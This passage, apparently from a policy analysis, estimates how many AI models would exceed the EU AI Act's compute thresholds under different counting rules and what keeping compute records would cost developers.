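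Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates were trained with 10^25 FLOP or more, and it could not rule out another 22. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the count had already reached the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of that year. For December 2026, 33 is only a minimum. Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. That list would be a better check, but the Commission does not appear to have published it yet.

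These figures do not translate directly into the number of models under the AI Act. Kumar and Manning include models that nobody offers in the EU but leave out companies that modify other developers' models. Epoch AI counts distinct large training runs, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appear as one model in its forecast.

Broader counting would probably add few models. Kumar and Manning expect 53 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026. Their method implies roughly equal numbers of models in each such factor of ten. If published estimates cover only pre-training, and the other stages make up 20% of the real total, then models with estimates between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 are actually above the threshold. That range contains about:

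53 × log10(1.25) ≈ 5 models

The forecast would rise from 77 to about 82. If the other stages made up half of the total, it would rise by about 16 instead. These figures are rough and may be slightly low, because older models cluster at smaller sizes.

Some models are close to the threshold, such as Inflection-2.5. Its developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI listed it at 10^25 because it outperforms an earlier model for which the developer had reported that amount. Where developers give too little information, Epoch AI often estimates compute from test scores. When it checked this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With 22 models in doubt, better records would change the count more than a broader definition would.

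Coverage would grow much faster if the law treated every fine-tuned variant as a new model with full duties. The draft's one-tenth share is meant to prevent that.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, as Erben and colleagues recommend, would have a larger effect than any of these choices, reducing the forecast for 2026 from 77 models to 24. The threshold could also move with the largest model. Kumar and Manning expect about 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest. Counting more compute would then raise the largest model's total too, so it would matter mainly for models with an unusual mix of stages.

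### The cost of keeping count

No one has measured what a job list for a whole model would cost. As a rough starting point, the US Commerce Department's estimate for its 2024 reporting proposal comes to about 333 hours a year per company if 15 companies had to respond. At 150 dollars an hour, that is about 50,000 dollars, or about 0.3% of the computing cost in the example.

The draft requires a list from anyone who uses more than 10^24 FLOP on a model. If there are about as many models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP as between 10^25 and 10^26, about 130 models would need a list by the end of 2026. At 333 hours each, the lists would take about 43,000 hours, or a year's work for about 25 people. The true figure could easily be twice as high, since public databases miss many smaller models. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2025 but considered only 156 of them notable enough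 for its forecast.

The amount of work would also vary by developer. A developer that runs every stage on its own cluster already has most of the records, while one that buys data from several contractors has to negotiate for them. For the few additional models that exceed the threshold, the evaluations and security measures would almost certainly cost more than counting the compute.
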